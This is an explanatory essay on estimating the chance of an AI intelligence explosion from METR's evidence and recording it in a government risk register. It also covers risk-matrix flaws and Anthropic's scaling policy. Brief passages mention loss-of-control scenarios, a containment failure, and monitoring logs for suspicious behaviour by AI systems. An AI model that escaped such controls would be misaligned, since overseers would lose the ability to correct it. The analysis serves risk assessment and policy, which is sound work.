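$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(E\mid \text{not }X)}$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio again, this time comparing a future with her event to one without it. Her 4.6% is odds of about 0.048. If the evidence is four times likelier when an explosion is coming, her odds rise to 0.193, which is a probability of 16%. If it is only 1.5 times likelier, they rise to 0.072, or 7%. (Both ratios are illustrative, as are the other probabilities in this example.)

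To choose between 4 and 1.5, she has to ask how often she would see a report like METR's in a future without an intelligence explosion, rather than how alarming the report sounds.

A doubling by itself is weak evidence because she had already put the probability of a sustained doubling before the end of 2031 at 80%. A doubling is certain if her event happens, since a sixfold speed-up includes one, and still about 79% likely if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.79, or about 1.3, and her estimate rises to 5.8%.

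The early date makes the evidence stronger, because she had expected a doubling at some point in the next few years and METR reported one in the first year. A sixfold speed-up takes time to build, so suppose the chance of a doubling by October 2026 is 48% if an explosion is coming by 2031 and 12% if not, which makes the likelihood ratio now 4.

This assumes that the pace really doubled. What she actually has is a report, and METR might have reported "about 2" when the true factor was 1.3. Suppose METR would give that answer 80% of the time after a real doubling and 30% of the time without one. Then

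$$\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(E\mid\text{not }X)}=\frac{0.48\times0.8+0.52\times0.3}{0.12\times0.8+0.88\times0.3}=\frac{0.54}{0.36}=1.5$$

Accounting for measurement error alone lowers the ratio from 4 to 1.5 and the estimate from 16% to 7%. These results depend heavily on the assumed 30% chance that METR would mistakenly report a doubling. If that chance is only 10%, the ratio is about 2.4 and the estimate is 10%. Because the figure for all developers is 1.4 and the plausible range starts at 1.3, treating the doubling as certain is hard to justify, so 16% is better as an upper limit than as a best guess.

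How the study came about weakens the evidence a little more. McCandlish writes that Anthropic started the process "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", and outsiders have no comparable study of developers whose research might have sped up less. One report from a company that expected to find acceleration is weaker evidence about the whole field than the same report from a company picked at random.

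Using the same numbers, she would have had to lower her estimate if METR had found no doubling. The ratio would have been 0.46/0.64, or about 0.7, and her estimate would have fallen from 4.6% to 3.3%. An analyst who would have kept 4.6% in that case, on the grounds that one company proves little, isn't entitled to raise it now.

### Counting the evidence once

By the end of November the analyst has the August report, two system cards, METR's assessment and dozens of articles about it, all of which support a higher estimate. They rely largely on the same company's data about the same models. If she treated just three of them as if they were independent and multiplied her odds by 4 for each, she would reach 76%.

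For each new document, she should ask how likely it was *given what she already knew*. For example, once she has METR's findings, she might think the report Anthropic promised is 90% likely to broadly confirm them if an explosion is coming, and 85% likely if it isn't. The ratio is 1.06, so a confirmation should hardly change her estimate. A report that contradicted METR should change it more.

Independent evidence justifies a separate update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's tests of public models, so its results don't depend on Anthropic's internal scores. The results are only partly independent, though, because the same organisation produced both studies and the public models include Anthropic's.

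She can also count evidence twice when she consults other people. If she asks her five advisers again in December, their new answers will already reflect METR's findings, so she shouldn't apply her own ratio to them. She can either combine the new answers as they are or combine the old ones and apply the ratio. She can make the same mistake with her list of ways her reasoning might fail. One entry gave a 3% chance that AI would automate research much sooner than she had assumed. METR's findings are a reason to raise that 3%, but if she does so and also multiplies the total by 1.5, she counts them twice.

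### Indicators worth tracking

The best single indicator is a capability index that includes unreleased models and dates each one from when most of the company's staff could first use it. Release dates come too late, because by then a model may have been helping to build its successor for months. The index's weakness is that benchmarks saturate, so it could flatten when progress is fastest. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to saturation, and Kinniment and colleagues' full title says that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

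Other indicators are easier to get and also easier to misread:

| Indicator | Recent reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that AI leads at Anthropic | 26% | a share of work, with no information about speed |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level | counts quantity, and AI writes long code cheaply |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | 12 times | informal, and individuals aren't the company |
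| Revenue of leading AI companies | growing 8-fold a year | reflects prices, demand and which company is largest |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The trend is still useful, because if code per engineer stopped rising while the capability index kept accelerating, something other than AI coding would have to explain the acceleration.

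Revenue comes from paying customers, so a company can't raise it by tuning a model to a test. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. He also points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. This shift could account for some of the apparent acceleration.

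This change in the mix can make combined revenue growth accelerate even when no company's growth does. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold (the shares are invented). Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The analyst should therefore look at each company separately. The same caution applies to a capability index if the leading developer changes partway through.

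She should also track the time between one generation of models and the next, since an intelligence explosion would probably have to shorten it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every month or two. This doesn't yet show that the research cycle is that short, because a company can train several models at once. A model counts as a round of the self-improvement loop only if it helps build the next one before that one's design is settled. To check this, outsiders would need to know when each training run began and ended, and which model the researchers were using when they planned it.

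## Writing the risk register entry

By the end of November 2026, the analyst puts the probability of her event between 7% and 16%. Her government's register has room for two scores, for likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5. A minister who saw only those scores would miss most of what the analyst has learned, including her suspicion that her estimate is still too low.

### Multiplying two scores

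A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Officials score each risk on both, place it in the matching cell and deal first with the risks nearest the corner where both scores are highest. Many organisations also rank risks by multiplying the two scores, so a risk with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 ties with one that has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* gives an example from the UK's National Risk Register. A failure of the national electricity network scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, while a disaster in the Overseas Territories scores 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so both total 15.

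The tie is misleading because each step up the scale is a multiplication. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below. Professional Security reports that officials raised African swine fever's impact score from 2 to 3 because they now expected it to cost hundreds of millions of pounds instead of tens of millions. If every impact step is tenfold, going from 1 to 5 multiplies the cost by 10,000, while the same rise in likelihood multiplies the probability by only about 625. The table compares three risks on that assumption.

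| Likelihood | Impact | Product | Expected cost (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the middling risk highest, although its expected cost is a quarter of the rare, severe risk's. Adding the scores would make all three risks tie at 6, which is still wrong but doesn't rank the middling risk first.

Better arithmetic wouldn't solve the whole problem. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank risks in exactly the wrong order even if nobody multiplies anything. Let likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and call anything above 0.5 high. A hazard that is high on both gets a high rating, a hazard that is low on both gets a low rating, and a mixture gets a medium rating. Now suppose that worse hazards are rarer, so that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. Three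 such hazards would be:

| Severity | Likelihood | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | low |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | medium |

Every hazard on this line with a low rating has an expected harm above 0.125, and every hazard with a medium rating has an expected harm below 0.125. A manager who dealt with the medium ratings first would always pick the smaller risk, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Real registers tend to have a similar pattern, since the worst events are usually rare. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes another of his cases, in which the matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

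The rare and severe hazard in the last row of Cox's example got a higher rating than it deserved, so matrices don't always understate extreme risks. But a matrix that avoids such reversals limits how highly it can rate rare risks. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the ratings agree with the underlying numbers only if the designer follows certain rules, one of which is that no cell in the lowest likelihood column may have the top rating. That column goes down to zero, so it always includes some risks with almost no expected harm. An adviser who gives an intelligence explosion a 0.1% chance therefore could not give it the top rating in a matrix that follows Cox's rules, however bad the consequences.

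The lowest likelihood band can also hide large disagreements. In the UK's scheme it covers everything below 0.2%, so 0.18% and 0.009% get the same score although one is twenty times the other. The top impact level has no upper limit, so it can also group very different impacts together. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic has a 15% chance of killing 200,000 people in a country of 69 million, and an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone there. The expected deaths are 30,000 from the pandemic and 69,000 from AI. Both risks score 5 for impact, but multiplying likelihood and impact scores gives 20 for the pandemic and 5 for AI.

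The meaning of "catastrophic" varies just as much outside government registers. The Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. The analyst shouldn't copy that 10% into an entry about events that could end in extinction.

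Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that risk matrices start useful discussions, keep workshops on track and make priorities somewhat more consistent. These are good reasons to show a risk on a grid, but the analyst shouldn't rely on the grid to compare an intelligence explosion with a flood.

### How the UK scores its risks

The analyst borrows the UK risk register's likelihood scale because the register is one of the more carefully explained. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published in July. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A likelihood below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4 and anything above 25% scores 5.

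Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years, but the chance of an attack over only two, because malicious threats change faster. The analyst's event covers the five years from 2027 to 2031 and doesn't require malice, so the five-year period fits. At a constant hazard rate, her original 2% over five years would be only 0.8% over two, which falls in a lower band and would reduce the score from 3 to 2.

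The percentage applies to what officials call the reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". This is a sensible rule for floods, where planners need to know how many boats to buy and gain little from imagining a flood that covers the whole country. It is harder to apply to an intelligence explosion, because people worry about it mainly for its extremes. The analyst could take the explosion itself as her scenario, or an explosion that leads to a catastrophe. If she keeps her earlier 20% for the chance that an explosion would be catastrophic, the two choices give different scores:

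| Her estimate for the explosion | Score | Explosion that leads to catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (growth model and guesses) | 3 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 4.6% (after allowing for faulty reasoning) | 3 | 0.9% | 2 |
| 7% (METR's evidence, cautious reading) | 4 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 16% (METR's evidence at full strength) | 4 | 3.2% | 3 |

Her estimate more than doubled when she allowed for mistakes in her own reasoning, but neither score changed. When it then rose by a smaller proportion, from 4.6% to 7%, both scores went up. A minister who has her percentages can see both changes, but anyone who follows only the scores would miss the first and think the second was important.

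The official wording adds to the confusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the UK describes a 5–25% chance as "highly unlikely". The phrase must mean something else in the definition of the reasonable worst case, since many risks in the register are less likely than 5%. A minister who reads that an intelligence explosion is "highly unlikely" may not realise that the analyst means up to one chance in six.

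In the 2023 edition of the UK's risk register, officials also gave each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. They drew lines from each dot on the matrix to show how far away the true position might be. This is much better than a bare score, but the rating and the lines don't explain why an assessor suspects an error in one direction, or whether "low confidence" comes from missing data or from experts who disagree.

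### Where AI appears

AI first entered the UK risk register in 2023. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that it was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). By July 2026 he was a minister and spoke for the government about the new edition, as IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports. That edition added cyberattacks on water, police and data systems, which AI could make easier.

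The UK government treats AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage, rather than an acute risk, a distinct event that needs an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate document published in July 2025, covers 26 risks and gives none of them a likelihood score, on the grounds that probabilities are less useful for problems that are already under way and affect many systems at once. The AI chapter discusses bias, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and an arms race between countries. It mentions that AI could outpace safety measures, but does not mention recursive self-improvement.

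That approach suits an ageing population better than an intelligence explosion. The analyst's event would take six months and might well need an emergency response, so it fits the definition of an acute risk, even though the automation leading up to it is gradual. Filing it as chronic also leaves officials with no likelihood to revise when a report like METR's appears, and the government has promised the next edition only before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

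In February 2026, someone in Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Dan Jarvis, didn't promise an entry but pointed to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include such scenarios. A House of Lords Library briefing from around the same time describes the likelihood and impact of losing control as uncertain, and notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, the risk will become significant.

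By late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was much less relaxed, telling a committee of MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also relayed the government's AI Security Institute's view that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute was not certain of this. His warning can't replace a probability estimate, but it shows that the main public register can lag well behind what a government's specialists are telling its leader.

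### What reviewers recommended for extreme risks

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), a House of Lords committee said officials should consider how vulnerable the country is to a risk, as well as how likely and how damaging it might be. Considering vulnerability is useful here because a government can find out whether it could detect an intelligence explosion even if it doesn't know how likely one is. The committee also called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a government chief risk officer, so that somebody would be responsible for risks that no single department covers.

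The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method behind the UK register and recommended that officials consider several scenarios for each risk instead of a single reasonable worst case. The analyst can therefore enter both an explosion and a catastrophe, each with its own probability, instead of choosing one. The reader can then see how much of the difference between the two probabilities comes from her 20%.

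The United States assesses the most extreme risks separately. Congress required this in a 2022 law, and RAND, a research organisation, published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It compares six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and supervolcanoes. Because it leaves out lesser risks such as heatwaves, they don't draw attention away from an intelligence explosion, and human extinction doesn't have to share an impact level with a long power cut. RAND also considers how AI could make some of the other hazards worse. This is important for planning but complicates a register, because an official who adds up the entries could count the same pandemic twice, once under disease and once under AI.

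In the EU, developers have to assess the risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, and its systemic-risk duties apply to the most advanced models. The code names four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also notes. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An intelligence explosion isn't on the list, but developers must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk.

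The code calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm, but developers can give them in words. "Unlikely" and "high" would be enough, which allows all the problems of a risk matrix. The code's rule about what risk a developer may accept is better, because the developer must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible errors in its assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Because the margin applies to the decision, the developer can be cautious without distorting the estimate.

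RAND's approach, a global assessment every few years, is too infrequent to track a developer whose pace doubles in one year. Under the EU's approach, a developer assessing its own model could correctly conclude that the model is safe, even if competition between several developers is bringing an intelligence explosion closer.

### A specimen entry

In her own entry, the analyst chooses a central estimate of 10%, which allows for a small chance that METR reported a doubling by mistake. The entry and its figures are illustrative.

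| Field | Entry on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one AI developer makes three years' worth of AI progress, at the average pace of 2024–25, within six months. AI systems' research work accounts for at least half of the extra speed. |
| Period | January 1, 2027, to December 31, 2031. Evidence may emerge until the end of 2032. |
| Central estimate | 10% (UK score 4). Earlier estimates: 2%, then 4.6%. |
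| Range | 7–16%, depending on how far we trust METR's finding that one developer's pace has doubled. |
| Confidence in the evidence | Low. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, the best evidence comes from one company, and the company redacted much of it. |
| Direction of suspected error | If the estimate is badly wrong, it is more likely too low. Reasons not yet in the figure: no outsider has studied the other leading developers in similar depth, and sceptical panels have underestimated AI test scores. Reason to doubt this: better test scores may not carry over to research. |
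| Severity | UK score 5, with no upper limit. We put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if the event happens, so about 2% overall (UK score 3). The worst outcomes include human extinction. |
| Dissenting views | Before METR's report, five advisers gave 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The lowest expects a shortage of computing power for experiments. The highest expects each gain to make the next one easier. A colleague puts the chance of catastrophe after an explosion at 60%. |
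| Indicators | For each leading developer: the pace of progress on a capability index that includes unreleased models; the time between generations of models; the share of research that AI leads. |
| Owner | The head of the government's AI risk unit, by name. A different team sets the probability. |
| Review date | March 1, 2027, and every three months after that. |
| Events that force an early review | An outside evaluator finds that a developer has tripled its pace. An AI system succeeds at half of a set of month-long research projects. A leading developer loses its outside evaluators. A similar study of another developer finds no acceleration. Governments agree on a binding slowdown. |

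The range covers only uncertainty about how much weight METR's report deserves, and three of the five advisers gave answers below it. The entry therefore explains what the range depends on and lists the advisers' answers separately, because a reader might mistake the range for the limits of reasonable opinion. It also dates those answers. An adviser who said 2% in the summer may have changed her mind since, and the official who reads the entry in March should know that nobody has asked her again.

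The 20% under severity also needs review, because the analyst chose it when her event still included milder speed-ups. Three years of progress in six months would leave less time to respond, so 20% may now be too low. She marks it for the March review rather than changing it now, because she has no new evidence about how well governments and companies would cope.

The owner must be able to do something about the risk. The House of Lords Library notes that the UK's science department has had a Central AI Risk Function since 2023, which works with the AI Security Institute. Such a unit would be a natural owner, but UK departments that own risks also score them, and a department that wants AI to boost the economy might be reluctant to score the risk highly. The UK partly deals with this by having outside experts challenge the scores. The analyst goes a little further by letting a different team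 set the number.

The owner also needs data that only AI companies have. Gevao's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises proposals from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that would require these companies to report serious incidents to the government. This would help with containment failures such as the one at OpenAI in July 2026, but it might not reveal an acceleration, because a developer could triple its pace without any incident. Detecting an acceleration would require a separate duty on companies to report their pace.

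Government measurements can fill some of the gap. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling every five months or less. These figures are a useful check because they don't come from Anthropic's internal scores, but they measure hacking rather than research, so the analyst leaves them out of her main indicators.

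The analyst includes triggers for early review that would lower the estimate as well as ones that would raise it. If only alarming news could prompt an early review, the estimate would rise quickly and fall slowly, and after a few years it would be too high just because of how reviews were scheduled. Unlike the other triggers, the one about evaluators would require her to interpret a lack of measurements. If a developer stopped letting outsiders measure its pace, her confidence in the evidence should fall even if her estimate stayed the same.

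Reviewing the entry every three months makes sense even for a five-year risk, because her estimate more than doubled in November alone. A developer that met her definition would complete an intelligence explosion in six months, so the whole event could begin and end between two yearly reviews.

### What "possibly underestimated" means

An analyst who believes her estimate is too low should normally raise it. If she expects the next review to move it from 10% to 15% on average, then 15% is already her real estimate, and the 10% in the register is wrong. So she shouldn't use the field for suspected error to record a higher number that she is unwilling to defend.

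It can, however, record that the possible errors are lopsided. Suppose that another thorough study of a leading developer will come out before March. The analyst thinks there is a 75% chance that it will lower her estimate to 5%, and a 25% chance that it will raise it to 25%. Then

$$0.75\times 5\%+0.25\times 25\%=10\%$$

Her 10% is the right number to enter today. In this illustrative case, it will probably turn out to be five points too high, but it could instead be fifteen points too low. Writing "low confidence" would not tell a minister this, and neither would giving a range, which shows the ends but not how likely each is. A minister who knows this can ask for the study sooner, or prepare for the 25% case while it is still the less likely one.

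The field is also useful when the official figure differs from the analyst's own estimate. Many registers contain numbers that a committee agreed on or that officials can support with published documents. If the committee had kept 4.6% because METR's strongest evidence was secret, the analyst could record that she would have chosen 10% and why. Without that note, her successor would assume that everyone had accepted 4.6%.

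The reasons make the field more than a general expression of worry, because an official can check each one and delete it when it no longer applies. For example, if METR studied a second developer and found the same acceleration as at Anthropic, the analyst would raise the estimate and remove "no outsider has studied the other leading developers" from the entry, or at least narrow it. If she left it in, the next reader might adjust for it again. She leaves out the possibility that smarter AI speeds up research in ways her growth equation omits, because she already counted it when she raised her estimate from 2% to 4.6%.

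### Would a higher score or a separate list work better?

Many officials would deal with a suspected underestimate by adding a point to the likelihood score. The one real advantage of this is that a minister with 95 risks to consider would notice the higher score even if they looked only at the grid and never opened the entry.

But the extra point would have hidden a change in the analyst's estimate. Suppose she had added it in October, when her estimate was 4.6%, and entered a 4 instead of a 3. In November, METR's evidence would have raised her estimate to 10%, which is also a 4, so the register would have shown no change in the month when she learned the most. She could add another point and enter a 5, but then she would be claiming a probability above 25%, which she doesn't believe.

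Other officials would start adding a point for caution too. If every department did this, the ranking would stay much the same, except that risks already at 5 couldn't rise and would lose their lead. Readers who knew about the habit would subtract a point from every entry, including those from the few departments that had scored honestly. Raising the impact score instead isn't possible, because an intelligence explosion already has the maximum. A better way to get the minister's attention is to put a small upward arrow next to the 4 on the grid, to direct the minister to the reasons in the entry.

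A separate list for extreme risks is a stronger alternative. Officials could drop the impact scale that stops at 5 and compare an intelligence explosion with a nuclear war by the number of people each might kill. They could also look further ahead than five years, which matters if the yearly hazard rate is rising. RAND's assessment shows that a government can commission such a comparison.

A risk on a separate list could end up with no owner and no deadline. The UK's treatment of AI is a warning, because moving it into the *Chronic Risks Analysis* left it without a published likelihood score and with much less frequent updates. Officials also need a rule for what belongs on the list. If they admit only risks below 1%, the analyst's event would never have qualified, though a catastrophe caused by it would have qualified until November. If they admit anything that could kill most of humanity,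 they will have to decide whether a single sceptical adviser can keep a risk off the list.

The analyst can get most of the benefits by keeping the entry in the main register, with its owner and review date, and copying the severity field into a short list of extreme risks. Both documents would then use the same probability, and an official who revised it in one would have to revise it in the other.

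## Choosing a response to an uncertain low probability

A minister who reads the register entry has to decide which measures to fund. The difference between 7% and 16% changes that decision for only some of them.

### When the exact number matters

Suppose an intelligence explosion would cost the country 1,000 units on average. The analyst thinks an explosion has a 20% chance of being catastrophic, so the 1,000 could stand for a loss of 5,000 in a catastrophe and no loss otherwise. A measure that cuts the probability $p$ of an explosion by a tenth then saves

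$$0.1\times p\times 1{,}000 = 100p$$

units on average. If the measure costs 1 unit, it pays whenever $p$ is above 1%. If it costs 10 units, it pays only above 10%. (The units, costs and effects are illustrative.)

| Probability of an explosion | Net gain from the 1-unit measure | Net gain from the 10-unit measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (lowest adviser) | −0.9 | −9.9 |
| 2% (first estimate) | +1 | −8 |
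| 4.6% (second estimate) | +3.6 | −5.4 |
| 7% (bottom of the current range) | +6 | −3 |
| 10% (central estimate) | +9 | 0 |
| 16% (top of the current range) | +15 | +6 |
| 40% (highest adviser) | +39 | +30 |

The cheap measure is worth its cost at every estimate the analyst has held, so the minister could have approved it before METR went to Anthropic. The expensive measure breaks even at the analyst's central estimate, so whether it is worth buying depends on where the true probability lies in the 7–16% range.

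The other two inputs matter just as much, though people argue about them less. The colleague who gives an explosion a 60% chance of being catastrophic would put the average loss at 3,000 units. The expensive measure would then be worthwhile at any probability above 3.3%, which covers the whole range. If the measure cut the probability by a twentieth instead of a tenth, both break-even points would double. Officials usually have even less evidence about how well a safeguard works than about how likely the danger is.

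The same arithmetic shows what further research is worth. The analyst thinks a new study has a 75% chance of lowering her estimate to 5% and a 25% chance of raising it to 25%. If the minister buys the expensive measure today, the average gain is zero. If the minister waits and buys only if the estimate rises to 25%, there is a 25% chance of gaining 15 units, which averages 3.75. The study is therefore worth up to 3.75 units for this decision, provided the measure still works when it starts later. The study is worth nothing for the decision about the cheap measure, because 5% and 25% are both above that measure's 1% threshold.

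### Rules for deciding

So far, the minister has minimised expected loss. This rule uses only the mean of the analyst's distribution for $p$, because the gain rises linearly with $p$. If the mean is 10%, the cheap measure is worth taking and the expensive one breaks even, however wide the range around 10% is, which bothers people who don't trust the 10%.

Decision-makers may prefer a robust choice, one that turns out tolerably across several estimates. One way to find it is to compare regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could be than the best one available. Within the 7–16% range, buying the expensive measure wastes at most 3 units, while refusing it forgoes up to 6, so the minister should buy. If the minister also includes the original 2% estimate, buying could waste 8 units, and refusing looks better. If the five advisers' answers set the limits, buying could waste 9.9 units and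 refusing could forgo 30, so the rule favours buying again. The result therefore depends on whose estimates are included, which may be no easier to settle than the probability itself. A stricter version accepts only measures whose benefits exceed their costs under every estimate, so a single adviser's estimate of 0.1% can rule out even the cheap measure.

Precaution comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference. It holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That supports the cheap measure but offers little support for the expensive one, whose cost-effectiveness is uncertain. The strong form forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe, which would mean halting automated AI research.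 The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution forbids every option, because inaction and regulation carry dangers too. A country that halts may, for example, leave the technology to a less careful rival, so strong precaution works only if one option is clearly safer than the rest.

Another approach is to commit in advance to act when a measurement passes a threshold. The minister might promise to buy the expensive safeguard if an outside evaluator finds that a developer has tripled its pace. This lets people choose the threshold while they are calm and don't yet know whom it will hurt. By the time a developer triples its pace, its managers will have a lot to lose by slowing down, and they will find reasons why the measurement is misleading. The promise also saves money if the threshold is never reached, but the safeguard may arrive too late.

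### Safeguards that take longer than the warning

Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Suppose the expensive measure takes two years to build, and the minister waits for a tripling before ordering it. If the developer's pace keeps multiplying by 1.9 a year, the steepest path the analyst considered, it goes from a factor of 3 to a factor of 6 in about 13 months, so the measure is ready 11 months too late. If the minister instead ordered it on December 1, 2026, it would still be a few months late, since that path reaches 6 in the summer of 2028. On the slower path, which starts at 1.4 and reaches 6 in early 2031, a measure ordered on that date would be ready more than two years early.

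The warning may also come late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened to it. One reason is that faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a model.

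Splitting the measure into stages helps. Suppose design, permits and hiring cost 2 units and take the first year, and construction costs 8 units and takes the second. The minister pays for the first stage now and commits to the second if a developer triples its pace. If the chance of a tripling is 40%, the average cost is

$$2+0.4\times 8=5.2$$

units instead of 10. The protection is nearly the same, because no developer can sustain a factor of 6 without also sustaining a factor of 3. The break-even probability falls to 5.2%, below the whole current range. But construction would take 12 of the 13 months between the tripling and the factor of 6, and a study as long as METR's eleven weeks would use up more than the remaining month. For the plan to work, evaluators must already be inside the company and measuring when the pace triples. That makes permanent access for evaluators one of the first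 things to buy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't always wait for future AI systems to help with these problems, because some problems will arrive before AI is capable enough to help and some opportunities to deal with them will close early. The chance to get inspection rights is a plausible example, since a government can get them more easily while several developers are competing than after one has pulled far ahead.

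### What the companies have promised

AI companies' thresholds are commitments of this kind, and one is now being tested. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models. Zinner reports that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will at this point carry out ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will also test its models' alignment systematically and become better at finding "jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards, than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will publish its progress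 and let at least one outside party review it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the jailbreak goal on October 6, almost three months early, by comparing an automated system with outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters.

None of this obliges Anthropic to slow down. The policy contains much more demanding standards, such as a strong argument that not even the company's chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, but these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and when it has strong evidence that every such competitor has strong safety measures and its own are worse. If several companies are close together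 and one of them is careless, neither promise applies. This may well be the current situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The response also depends heavily on who decides. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

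Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to keep this commitment regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some unilateral commitments remain, including one to pursue the relevant goals on the company's safety roadmap, but the policy calls those goals "not hard commitments".

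*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, predicts that some people will be upset, but argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. So the old promise was weaker than many readers thought, but it still had some value because outsiders could accuse the company of breaking a rule, which is harder to do with a goal.

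On November 30, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and would extend the delay in January if safety progress was unsatisfactory. He attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety rather than to any particular incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

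A fixed two-week wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. It makes a six-month round about 8% longer, but a one-month round almost 50% longer. If AI shortened each round from six months to one, the wait would reduce the speed-up from sixfold to about fourfold. This assumes that every round brings the same gain and that nothing useful happens during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. Anthropic can also abandon the wait at any time.

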